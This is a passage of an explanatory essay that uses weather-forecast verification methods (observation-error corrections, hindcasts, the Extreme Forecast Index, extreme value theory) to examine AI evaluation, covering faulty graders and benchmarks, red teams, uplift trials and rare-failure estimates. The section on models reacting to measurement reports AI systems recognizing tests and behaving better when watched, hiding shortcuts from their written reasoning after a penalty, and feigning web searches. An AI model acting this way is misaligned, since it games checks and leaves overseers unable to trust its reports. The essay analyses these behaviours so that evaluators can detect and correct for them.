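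The extra work matters because the choice of reference data can change the conclusion. Messori and colleagues describe a study whose conclusion about forecasts of tropical cyclone strength reversed when the researchers replaced ERA5 with best-track data.

### Correcting a score for bad observations

If observations contain errors, a proper score rewards the best forecast of the observations rather than of the truth. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that the score can then favor the worse forecaster, and that it can hide a real change in skill if the quality of the observations changes over time.

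Suppose a district has a 30% chance of a tornado on each of many days. Spotters never report a false tornado, but they miss one in three real ones, so they report tornadoes on only 20% of days. A forecaster who always says 20% will get a better Brier score against these reports than one who correctly says 30%.

Ferro's solution is to change the score so that, on average, it equals the score the forecaster would have received against the truth. Let r₀ be the chance that observers report an event that didn't happen, and r₁ the chance that they miss one that did. If f is the forecast and y is the report (1 for an event, 0 for none), the corrected Brier score is

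(f − y)² + r_y × [(f − y)² − (f − 1 + y)²] / (1 − r₀ − r₁)

where r_y means r₁ if observers reported an event and r₀ if they didn't. In the tornado example, r₀ is 0 and r₁ is 1/3. The table gives the expected scores, with lower ones better.

| Forecast | Against the truth | Against the reports | Against the reports, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Always 20% | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

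The same error rates can correct a frequency:

true frequency = (reported frequency − r₀) / (1 − r₀ − r₁)

Here that gives 0.20 / (2/3), or 30%.

The error rates are hard to determine. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment*, which deals with tornado spotting and pilots' reports of icing, gets them from more trustworthy "gold standard" data or from expert opinion. If the two rates, r₀ and r₁, add up to nearly 1, the reports contain almost no information and the corrected score becomes unreliable.

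The formula also assumes that the observers' errors are independent of the forecast. That is wrong for temperatures close to a record, which are hard to forecast and easy to misclassify. Wessel and colleagues therefore estimated separate error rates for ten ranges of forecast probability. This version still estimates the score against the truth correctly on average, but it is no longer proper. They treated each dataset in turn as the truth, and the machine-learned ensembles scored better on extremes both times, so the ranking probably doesn't depend on which of the two datasets is used. But the correction can't remove errors that both datasets share, and they may well share some, because ECMWF produced both with versions of the same model.

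### Automated graders

AI evaluators rely on automated graders, benchmark answers, expert red teams and trials with people. These are all less direct than a thermometer, and each has its own r₀ and r₁. The studies below don't discuss weather, so applying Ferro's correction to them is an inference.

An automated grader, which is a program or another AI model, decides whether an answer passes a particular check, and this may differ from whether the model did the job. *Veritas* (2026) tested the official graders of several benchmarks by giving them answers of known quality. In a coding benchmark called DeepSWE, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the correct solution with one piece removed. In another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, the grader is an AI model. It gave a different verdict when run again on the same input on 72 of 500 tasks, and it rejected a correct answer that had been reworded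 on 47. The graders were sometimes too strict but more often too lenient.

Leniency matters most when real successes are rare. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a dangerous task and the grader passes 30. Tests on known answers show that the grader passes 2% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. The corrected success rate is

(0.03 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02 − 0.10) ≈ 1.1%

so about 20 of the 30 passes are mistakes. If the grader really passes 3% of wrong answers, the corrected rate is zero. Distinguishing 2% from 3% would take roughly 800 answers that evaluators already know to be wrong, so for rare successes it may be cheaper to have an expert read all 30 passes. That wouldn't find successes that the grader failed, but at a 10% miss rate there should be only one or two.

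*BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking tasks, shows how to check whether such errors affect a ranking. It compared its AI grader with 1,356 judgments that people had agreed on, estimated how often the grader was wrong, and then randomly changed the grader's verdicts at those rates in 500 simulations. The top two models kept their places every time, while those in third to fifth place sometimes swapped. This is reassuring about random errors, but the simulations used the same error rates for every model, so they couldn't detect a grader that was more lenient towards one model's style of writing. Such leniency would be the closest equivalent to a weather dataset that favors the models trained on it.

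### Benchmark answers

A faulty answer key can produce wrong scores even when the grader makes no mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 software problems with tests that a correct repair should pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model often failed. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. One test required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned, so it rejected good repairs.

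Those 82 problems alone are 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate, given in *SWE-bench Verified*, of a 5% to 10% error rate. If they were all unsolvable, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because its training data contained some of the relevant information. Every model OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions word for word. Faulty tests therefore lowered the models' scores, and exposure to the answers raised them.

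Contamination, AI researchers' term for a model's exposure to test material during training, is worse than training a weather model on ERA5, because the AI model may have been trained on the answers themselves. The weather model learns ERA5's general tendencies, but its training data doesn't include the temperatures for the test year.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. By July it had withdrawn that recommendation, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By that estimate, even if the top model solved every sound task, it must also have passed about a third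 of the broken ones, either because their tests were too easy or because it had guessed or already seen requirements that the tasks didn't state.

An audit's findings depend on which results the auditors check. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was bound to find overly strict tests and miss most of the overly lenient ones. *Veritas* deliberately submitted wrong answers and found mostly tests that were too lenient. Scoring weather models only on days that set records creates a similar bias. Auditors need a random sample of both passes and failures to estimate how often tests reject correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

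The problem may be worst in safety tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The audit reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks, 42.2% of those about safety and alignment, and 13.2% of those in mathematics. Safety questions seldom have a single numerical answer, so their graders have to make harder judgments.

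The auditing agent also makes mistakes. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of its major findings and at least partly confirmed 91%. In a separate test, the agent found 14 of 21 faults that a benchmark's maintainers had identified. False findings raise the 25.7% figure and missed faults lower it, so the true share could be higher or lower.

### Expert red teams

A red team is a group of experts who try to get a model to do something harmful. Its results measure what those experts managed in the time they had. As in other capability tests, a confirmed success is much stronger evidence than a failure. Similarly, a confirmed sighting by a tornado spotter is good evidence, but a tornado in an empty field may go unreported. In the correction, r₀ can be close to zero while r₁ is large and unknown.

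One way to estimate the misses comes from counting wild animals. Suppose two red teams work separately on the same model. The first finds 12 serious problems and the second finds 10, including 6 of the first team's 12. The second team therefore found half of the problems known to exist from the first team's work. If it also found half of all the others, there are about 20 in total. Together the teams found 16, so about 4 remain. (These numbers are invented.)

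The estimate will be too low if both teams find the same problems easy and the same ones hard, which is likely when they have similar training. Hiring people from different fields would help. A developer also has to account for search effort before comparing models. If it doubles the size of its red team and finds more problems, the new model may be no more dangerous than the old one, just as extra spotters can make tornadoes seem more common.

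Red teams also can't safely build a biological weapon to see whether a plan works, so they have to judge plans on paper, as the graders did when they scored the feasibility of reports written with Claude Mythos 5.2. These scores measure expert opinion, and experts may overrate a plan that reads well or reject one that would have worked.

### Randomized trials with people

A randomized trial can measure what people accomplish with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial of virus-related laboratory work whose results surprised Parry and colleagues' forecasters. The researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, without protocols or human guidance. Assessors who didn't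 know participants' groups judged whether each task had succeeded.

Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not significant, but the results are also consistent with AI more than doubling the success rate. Detecting a true doubling from 6.6% with 80% probability would take more than 300 people in each group.

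Partial progress gives more information, and a modest benefit from AI seems more likely than none. In cell culture, the first of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 steps, though these results aren't independent, because the same people went through the steps in sequence. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

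In tests on a computer, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The two results are compatible, because answering a question about an experiment is different from doing it. An evaluator who wants to know what people could do in a laboratory should give much more weight to Hong's trial, just as a forecaster interested in one town should give more weight to a thermometer there than to the value for a grid cell.

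The trial has its own representativeness error. Most participants were undergraduates, who may differ from a determined attacker in skill, patience and motivation. They also had to get useful answers out of the models, and Zhang and Knight's team found that models working alone often beat novices using them. Trials are also slow. Hong's trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February, so they apply to models much weaker than those of December 2026.

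### When the model reacts to the measurement

Unlike the weather, which is the same whether or not anyone measures it, an AI model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. On one SWE-bench problem, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior" and added a feature that the instructions didn't require.

Mythos 5.2 apparently recognized a test in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts. This hit rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary conversations the model takes for tests. If the false alarm rate were 40%, the model could hardly tell the two apart, and its behavior in tests would probably be a fair guide to its behavior in use. If it were 1%, the audit could be badly misleading, because the model might behave differently when it recognizes a test. Evaluators should therefore measure recognition on real conversations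 as well.

Evaluators also need to know whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases it takes to be real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 43% of tests and never mistakes real use for a test, auditors will find misbehavior in 1.1% of their tests. If its successor behaves the same way but recognizes 90% of tests, they will find misbehavior in only 0.2%. The developer might report a fivefold improvement, although users would still see misbehavior in 2% of cases. This is Ferro's second problem, in which a change in the quality of the observations looks like a change in what they measure.

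Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it did. In October 2026 Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

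An observer relying only on the reasoning could have seen at most about 89% of the shortcuts before the penalty and 64% after it. After the penalty, an observer still using the old miss rate would estimate a total of about 113 from 100 visible shortcuts, when the true total would be about 157. A weather service can reuse last year's error rates for its spotters because tornadoes don't adapt to being observed, but AI evaluators have to estimate the rates again for each new model and after any training that could have affected what they measure.

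### Which checks still work

Success on a difficult task is the most robust result, because a model can't complete the task by pretending. If the grader is sound and the answer wasn't in the training data, a pass is good evidence of the ability even if the model detected that it was being tested. Detecting the test mainly undermines reassuring results, such as failing at a dangerous task or behaving well.

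Checks on what a model did are also more robust than checks on the reasons it gave. Google must have had evidence besides the reasoning to know that the model was taking shortcuts it didn't mention. In a coding task, evaluators can examine the finished program and the record of commands the model ran. Developers shouldn't train on all of these checks, because a model may learn to pass them without doing what the developer wanted. Meteorologists can leave some stations out of an analysis so that those stations' readings stay independent of it, and developers could likewise reserve some checks for evaluation. A reserved check gradually loses its independence if the developer keeps revising the model until it passes.

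Evaluators can also compare audit results with records of ordinary use, where there is no test for the model to recognize. If an audit finds misbehavior in 1% of cases and a random sample of similar real requests shows 2%, the model may have behaved better in the audit because it recognized the test. The same people should grade both samples without knowing which is which, so that differences between graders aren't mistaken for differences in behavior. This comparison works for common kinds of misbehavior. A sample of 10,000 real cases would include about 200 examples at a rate of 2%, but probably none at a rate of one in a million.

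## Hindcasts: testing a method on cases whose outcome is known

A new weather model has no track record. It would need years of forecasts to build one, and by then the weather service will probably have replaced it. Meteorologists therefore run the new model on past dates and compare its forecasts, called hindcasts or reforecasts, with the weather that followed.

### How ECMWF reruns the past

ECMWF's sub-seasonal system forecasts up to 46 days ahead. The center makes reforecasts with it for every odd-numbered date except 29 February. For 19 October, for example, it starts the current model from the weather on that date in each of the past 20 years. Each reforecast has 11 members, compared with 101 in the real-time forecast. ECMWF's *Detailed model description* lists these settings for Cycle 50r1, the model version introduced in May 2026. For medium-range forecasts, which extend up to 15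 days ahead, the center makes reforecasts for every fourth day.

At its sub-seasonal settings, ECMWF makes 40,920 hindcast runs a year (186 dates × 20 years × 11 members), more than the 36,865 runs in a year of real-time forecasts at this range. In early 2015, it ran only five members once a week for each of the 20 years, or about 5,200 runs a year.

The center spends this much computing power on past cases because real-time forecasts from one version of a model are "far too small" a sample to establish how good it is, according to ECMWF's *Creation of SUBS-M-Climate*. If a severe cold spell reaches a region in one winter out of five, there is an 80% chance that a new model's first winter will have none, while 20 past winters should contain about four. For rarer events, researchers can go back further. ECMWF's *Lower-resolution extended-range reforecasts for the period 1959-2023 (47R3)* describes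 a set of hindcasts that covers 65 years with a single model version and four start dates a month.

Reforecasts can't increase the number of extreme events on record, however. The 11 members and the overlapping start dates produce many forecasts of the same four cold spells, so the effective sample is closer to four than to thousands. The early decades also had far fewer observations, so reforecasts of those years start from a poorer estimate of the weather than today's forecasts do.

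### Bias and the model climate

A model that runs for weeks drifts towards its own typical weather, which may be warmer or wetter than the real weather. ECMWF's *SEAS5 user guide* (2017) explains that this bias depends on season, region and lead time, and can be as large as the usual year-to-year difference. A forecast of a cold January might therefore reflect only the bias.

Reforecasts show how large the bias is. Suppose a town's reforecasts for the same week in past years average 3°C, while the observed temperatures averaged 5°C. The model's forecasts are 2°C too cold on average, so a new forecast of 4°C is corrected to 6°C. The town should expect a milder week than usual, although the raw forecast was colder than usual. This works only if the reforecasts have the same bias as the real-time forecasts, so ECMWF makes them with a system as close as possible to the real-time one.

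The full set of reforecast values for a place, time of year and lead time is called the model climate. The sub-seasonal model climate combines 20 years, five start dates and 11 members, which gives 1,100 values, only 11 of them in the top 1%. An earlier medium-range version used nine start dates and had 1,980 values. According to ECMWF's *Creation of M-Climate*, that many were needed to reduce sampling noise in the tails.

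### The Extreme Forecast Index

A probability doesn't show whether a forecast is unusual. In ECMWF's *Extreme forecast index*, the example is a 30% chance of more than 20 millimeters of rain in six hours in July, which would be extreme in Cairo but not in New Delhi. The Extreme Forecast Index (EFI) deals with this by comparing the ensemble with the model climate:

EFI = (2/π) ∫₀¹ (p − F(p)) / √(p(1 − p)) dp

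Here F(p) is the share of ensemble members below the model climate's p quantile, which is the level that a fraction p of its values fall below. The square root gives extra weight to both ends of the climate. The integral equals the simple average over the members of (4/π) arcsin(√q) − 1, where q is the fraction of the model climate that a member exceeds.

| Share of the model climate that the member exceeds | Contribution to the EFI |
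|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.59 |
| 99% | 0.87 |
| 100% | 1 |

The index runs from −1 to 1. In ECMWF's experience, values between 0.5 and 0.8 usually mean that unusual weather is likely, and values above 0.8 usually mean that very unusual or extreme weather is likely. A forecast with every member at the 90th percentile scores 0.59. If half the members are at the 99th percentile and half at the median, the score is only 0.44, even though the ensemble gives a 50% chance of extreme weather. The index therefore mixes how extreme the weather may be with how likely it is.

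An ensemble member that exceeds the highest value in the model climate contributes 1, whether the margin is one degree or ten. ECMWF therefore publishes a second index, the Shift of Tails, which is positive when at least 10% of the ensemble is beyond the model climate's 99th percentile and increases the further those members are beyond it.

The EFI relies on the assumption that a forecast that is extreme for the model indicates weather that is extreme for the real location. A constant bias doesn't distort the index, because it affects the forecast and the model climate equally. Messori and colleagues describe very large machine-learned ensembles that reproduced ECMWF's index with similar reliability and discrimination, although their overall accuracy was 12 to 18 hours behind that of the physics-based ensemble.

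### Running the new model beside the old one

Before a weather service replaces a model, it also runs the new version on the same days as the old one for a time, while users continue to rely on the old one. Using the same days makes the comparison much more precise, because a difficult day is usually difficult for both models. If each model's daily errors have variance σ² and the two sets of errors have correlation ρ, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, the service needs a tenth as many days for the same precision as it would if it tested the models on different days.

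ECMWF gave users months to prepare for Cycle 50r1. In the autumn before the switch, Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling (2025) described the changes in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*. In March, Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026) briefed users on the evaluation in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*. ECMWF also supplied test data and asked users to report problems. A more accurate version can still break a customer's software, and scores don't measure that.

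A trial run has an important advantage over a hindcast, because nobody can tune the model to outcomes that aren't known yet. But a trial of a few months may contain no hurricane or heat wave, so a weather service needs hindcasts too.

### What makes a hindcast valid

The forecaster must finalize the method before seeing how well it does. Someone who tries 20 useless corrections on the same past data has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes a test with a 5% false-positive rate (1 − 0.95²⁰). The forecaster must then confirm a good result on years not used to choose the correction.

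The method must also use nothing that people learned later. If a forecaster estimates a model's bias from 20 years of data and then tests the correction on one of those years, that year's outcome has influenced the correction, so the forecaster should leave that year out of the estimate. This problem is small, but it is much bigger for machine-learned models. A model trained on the weather of 1979 to 2017 has learned from the outcomes in 2010, so running it on that year isn't a fair test. Developers of physics-based models also adjust them to past weather, but they adjust far fewer numbers.

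This is partly why tests of machine-learned weather models have covered only one or a few years, a weakness that Bröcker and colleagues stress. They suggest cross-validation over several years as one remedy. A developer could train the model repeatedly, leaving out a different block of years each time, and test each version on the block left out of its training. That would provide decades of valid hindcasts, though they would come from closely related models rather than the one in daily use.

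Finally, nobody should pick the cases by their outcome. ECMWF avoids this by rerunning fixed dates whatever the weather was. Studies of single famous events are much less dependable. For the severe freeze that hit Texas in February 2021, one study in Messori and colleagues' review found that Aurora fell further behind a physics-based model as the lead time grew to a week. Another found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat HRES at several lead times for the same storm.

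### Testing today's evaluation on older AI models

AI evaluators could run their current tests on models released two or three years ago. People have since learned a lot about what those models can do and how they behave in use, so evaluators could check whether the tests would have led to the right conclusion at release. The design below is inferred from weather forecasting practice, and its figures are invented.

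The evaluators write down the tasks, the grading rules, the hours allowed for elicitation and the score that counts as crossing the threshold. They then test every major model released in a certain year, including the weak ones and the ones that caused no trouble. A separate team records what anyone got each model to do within two years of its release, and the evaluators don't see these records until they have given their verdicts.

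Suppose ten of 40 such models turned out to have the dangerous ability. The evaluation flags eight of those ten and five of the other 30, so its hit rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 17%. With only ten positive cases, the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from about 44% to 97%, and models from the same developer are too alike to count as fully independent. The test could still expose a poor evaluation, since one that flagged only two of the ten would almost certainly be unfit for use.

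GPT-4 Turbo would be a useful case for a hindcast because its score on buffer overflows rose so much once Google's team gave it better supporting software. But evaluators who know about that software could copy it, and their procedure would then get credit for a discovery that someone else made. To avoid this, they could use an automated search over instructions and tools that were available when the model came out.

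Older models could also provide an equivalent of the model climate. A score of 60% on a new cybersecurity test is hard to interpret by itself, but if 20 older models score between 5% and 30% on it, 60% is clearly unusual, even if the test is too easy or too hard overall.

Such a hindcast can check verdicts about abilities and common misbehavior, but no AI catastrophe has occurred to check predictions of catastrophe against.

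### Capability forecasts tested on later models

Researchers have already tried parts of this design on ordinary abilities. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) divides recent years into half-year periods with eight models in each. It calibrates methods of estimating ability on one period's models and tests them on the next period's. The eight include weaker models as well as the strongest so that a method that always gives high estimates scores poorly, which guards against the forecaster's dilemma.

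In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested six ways of extrapolating benchmark scores on 38 existing models. They then forecast future scores with one of these methods, which predicts a model's Elo rating (a measure based on people's head-to-head comparisons of answers) from its release date, and its benchmark score from that rating. They forecast that at the start of 2026, agents with little elicitation would score 54% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would score 87%.

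When OpenAI audited that benchmark in February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, so the forecast for the best agents was about six points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had expected any error to be an underestimate, because their method ignored recent gains from giving models more computing power to work on each answer. The benchmark's faulty problems may partly explain the error, since they could have put a score of 87% out of reach. A hindcast can miss any limit that the past cases never reached, so tests on earlier models couldn't have revealed such a ceiling if those models' scores were still far below it.

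### Misbehavior rates before and after release

OpenAI has compared predicted and actual rates of misbehavior for several models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader measured how often the replies fell into each of 20 categories of misbehavior, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tool use. Those rates were the forecasts. After release, the same grader measured the rates in real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

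OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15. A forecast should also beat a simple baseline, here the assumption that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score over all 20 was no better than the baseline's.

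Williams and colleagues emphasize the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation beat the baseline in 8 of them. But that selects cases by their outcome. A baseline that always predicts no change is bound to do badly when the change is large, and a forecaster who exaggerated every change would have an advantage on these cases.

It is fairer to select cases by the size of the forecast change than by the size of the actual change. The paper gives rates for nine categories of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 cases. The simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of them, and it got the direction right in 10 of those. Among the 13 cases with large actual changes, it got the direction right in 12, while OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got it right in 7. The simulation still looks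 useful under the fairer selection, though slightly less impressive.

Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the team also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The model and users then matched reality, so any remaining difference came mainly from the simulation. Most of the largest errors were of this kind. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. ECMWF's rule that a reforecast should match the real-time system as closely as possible applies here too.

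Weather practice also suggests correcting for the simulation's bias. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 and its actual rate was 56.0, or 1.49 times as high. Multiplying GPT-5.4's simulated rate of 36.5 by 1.49 gives 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4. Over all nine categories, though, this correction improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one unchanged. The typical error falls only from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4. One earlier model is too little data for estimating a bias, whereas ECMWF uses 20 years of hindcasts.

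The study's history shows why dates and versions matter. The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's summary describes the predictions only as "pre-registered". The March forecasts didn't clearly beat either the baseline or OpenAI's usual tests (p = 0.64 and 0.13). The April forecasts clearly beat the usual tests (p = 0.006), but the evidence weakened (p = 0.047) when the team corrected errors it had found after seeing the outcomes. Williams and colleagues published the results for all three versions, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the revisions.

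Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for models to recognize tests. When GPT-5.2 had to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labeled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional tests.

The method is harder to apply to agents, because an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the responses of files, websites and other tools. When that model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, an AI judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

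None of this measures what a determined attacker could get out of a model, because most users never try. Replayed conversations also can't reveal very rare behavior, and OpenAI puts the limit at about one message in 200,000. A forecast can be compared with an actual rate only if the developer releases the model. If an alarming forecast leads the developer to retrain or cancel the model, the forecast can't be tested, so the published record may contain too few such forecasts.

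### When the next model differs from the last

A hindcast shows how a method worked on past cases, but the next AI model may differ from all of them. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the simulation would work if models' capabilities changed suddenly. People also change how they use models over time. For the typical category of misbehavior, rates varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this.

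Meteorologists face the same objection, because the climate is warming. In a stable climate, a given year has a 1 in 40 chance of beating the previous 39. Heat records now fall much more often than that, and in Zhang and colleagues' data for 2020, they outnumbered cold records by almost five to one. Even a model climate whose period moves forward each year is slightly out of date. If a region warms by 0.4°C a decade, an average over the past 20 years is about 0.4°C too cool for the present, so the EFI will mark warm weather as unusual a little too often. A shorter period would reduce this error but leave fewer values in the tails.

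Past data are still useful despite warming. Machine-learned ensembles trained on earlier years forecast the record heat of 2022 better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. A hindcast can test whether a method copes with change, provided the past contains a similar one. AI evaluators could calibrate a method on models from before September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, and test it on the reasoning models that followed. If its error tripled at that point, developers should allow for an error at least as large at the next such change. There have been few changes of this size, so the estimate would be rough, and it would be of little use for a change much larger than any before.

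Leakage is another difficulty, because newer AI models are trained on text about older ones. If an AI model designs the tests or grades the answers, its training data may include reports that GPT-4 Turbo can exploit buffer overflows. Evaluators can check for this by asking the model to predict the verdict on each older model from the name alone. If it does better than chance, they should hide the names. If it can still identify older models from their answers, they should use an AI evaluator with an earlier training cutoff.

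*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a related problem for AI systems that forecast world events. A fair test needs questions whose answers became known after the system's training cutoff, but developers now release models sooner after that cutoff and replace them faster. This leaves a short testing period, which yields few questions and tests only short-range forecasts. If developers start updating their models' knowledge continuously, such tests may become impossible.

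The recorded outcomes change as elicitation improves. A model that seemed unable to do something in 2024 may turn out in 2027 to have been able to do it all along. Evaluators can deal with this by counting only the abilities found within a fixed period, such as two years from release, and leaving out models that haven't yet reached the end of it. Otherwise, recent models would look safer than they are, because people have had less time to find their hidden abilities.

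Evaluators could then use the same records to estimate how likely a new verdict is to prove wrong. Suppose a new model scores 10% on a dangerous task and the threshold is 30%. If people at least tripled the scores of 3 out of 10 comparable older models within two years, the new model has very roughly a 30% chance of reaching the threshold in the same period. Today's evaluators may be better at elicitation than those who tested the older models, which would make that estimate too high. They could check by retesting the older models with current methods and seeing how much of the later improvement they can reproduce. Developers would have to keep the old models working and let evaluators use them.

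## Estimating events too rare to appear in testing

Hindcasts can show how often a method went wrong in the past, but they say little about a kind of failure that has never been seen. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 requests and finds no dangerous answers. The model will soon handle millions of real requests, so the developer needs to know how high the failure rate could still be.

### The rule of three

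If each request leads to a failure with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The developer would need about three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

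The bound is an upper limit rather than a best guess, and the true failure rate may be zero. A single failure in testing raises the bound only to about 4.7/n. But even tiny rates matter for a popular service. A model that fails once in a million requests and gets a million requests a day will produce one failure a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

The bound is so weak because it ignores how close each test came to failure. A river that comes within ten centimeters of the top of its levee most years is more worrying than one that stays two meters below, though neither has flooded. Hydrologists use past peak water levels to estimate the chance of a higher one, and AI researchers have begun to make similar estimates from near misses.

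### Return levels

A 100-year return level is the flood height that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year. Floods above that level don't come at regular intervals, and someone who lives beside the river for 30 years has a 26% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰).

Extreme value theory lets analysts estimate return levels beyond the longest record. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of many independent values from the same distribution, such as the wettest day of the year. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into any definite shape as the number of values grows, the shape must belong to one family:

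P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. There is a highest possible value if ξ is negative, while a positive ξ gives a heavy tail, so very large values remain possible. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/σ)), the Gumbel distribution, and each tenfold increase in the return period adds roughly the same amount to the return level.

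The table gives return levels for a town's wettest day of the year, with μ at 60 millimeters and σ at 15. The numbers are invented.

| Return period | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 87 mm | 94 mm | 103 mm |
| 100 years | 105 mm | 129 mm | 173 mm |
| 1,000 years | 116 mm | 164 mm | 284 mm |

The estimates in the three columns are fairly close at ten years, where a 50-year record has several cases to compare. At 1,000 years, the highest is more than twice the lowest. A short record leaves ξ very uncertain, which most affects estimates for the rarest events, the ones people care about most. Pedram Hassanzadeh of the University of Chicago told Meteorological Technology International that Hurricane Harvey's floods in 2017 were considered a once-in-2,000-years event. A 50-year record has about a 2.5% chance of containing such an event.

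A 50-year record is too short to check a 2,000-year estimate, so Wikner, Lancelin and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Climate Emulators Quantify the Statistics of the Rarest Unseen Weather*, tested such estimates in a simulated climate. They trained two machine-learned models on 100 years of weather from a simple physics-based climate model, then compared the models' extremes with 92,000 further years from the physics-based model. The machine-learned models produced heat waves far rarer than any in their training data, but often with the wrong frequency. After a simple correction to their mean and spread, they estimated return levels more accurately than extreme value theory did from the same 100 years. This result is encouraging for both kinds of extrapolation, though the simulated climate was stable, unlike the real one.

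### Extrapolating from queries that almost failed

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies extreme value theory to AI models. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and one with a probability of 1 in a billion will both almost certainly look safe if a tester tries them once. But the first is more likely to show the behavior, just as one of two rivers that haven't flooded can be closer to the top of its levee.

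The method first turns each query's elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Jones and colleagues then rank the test queries by score and take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 scores at least as high as the top score, about two in 1,000 score at least as high as the second, and so on. If the scores have a Gumbel tail, plotting them against the logarithm of these shares gives roughly a straight line. They fit the line by least squares and extend it to shares too small to observe in the test.

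In this invented example, the developer has measured the first two rows and extended the line to get the others.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
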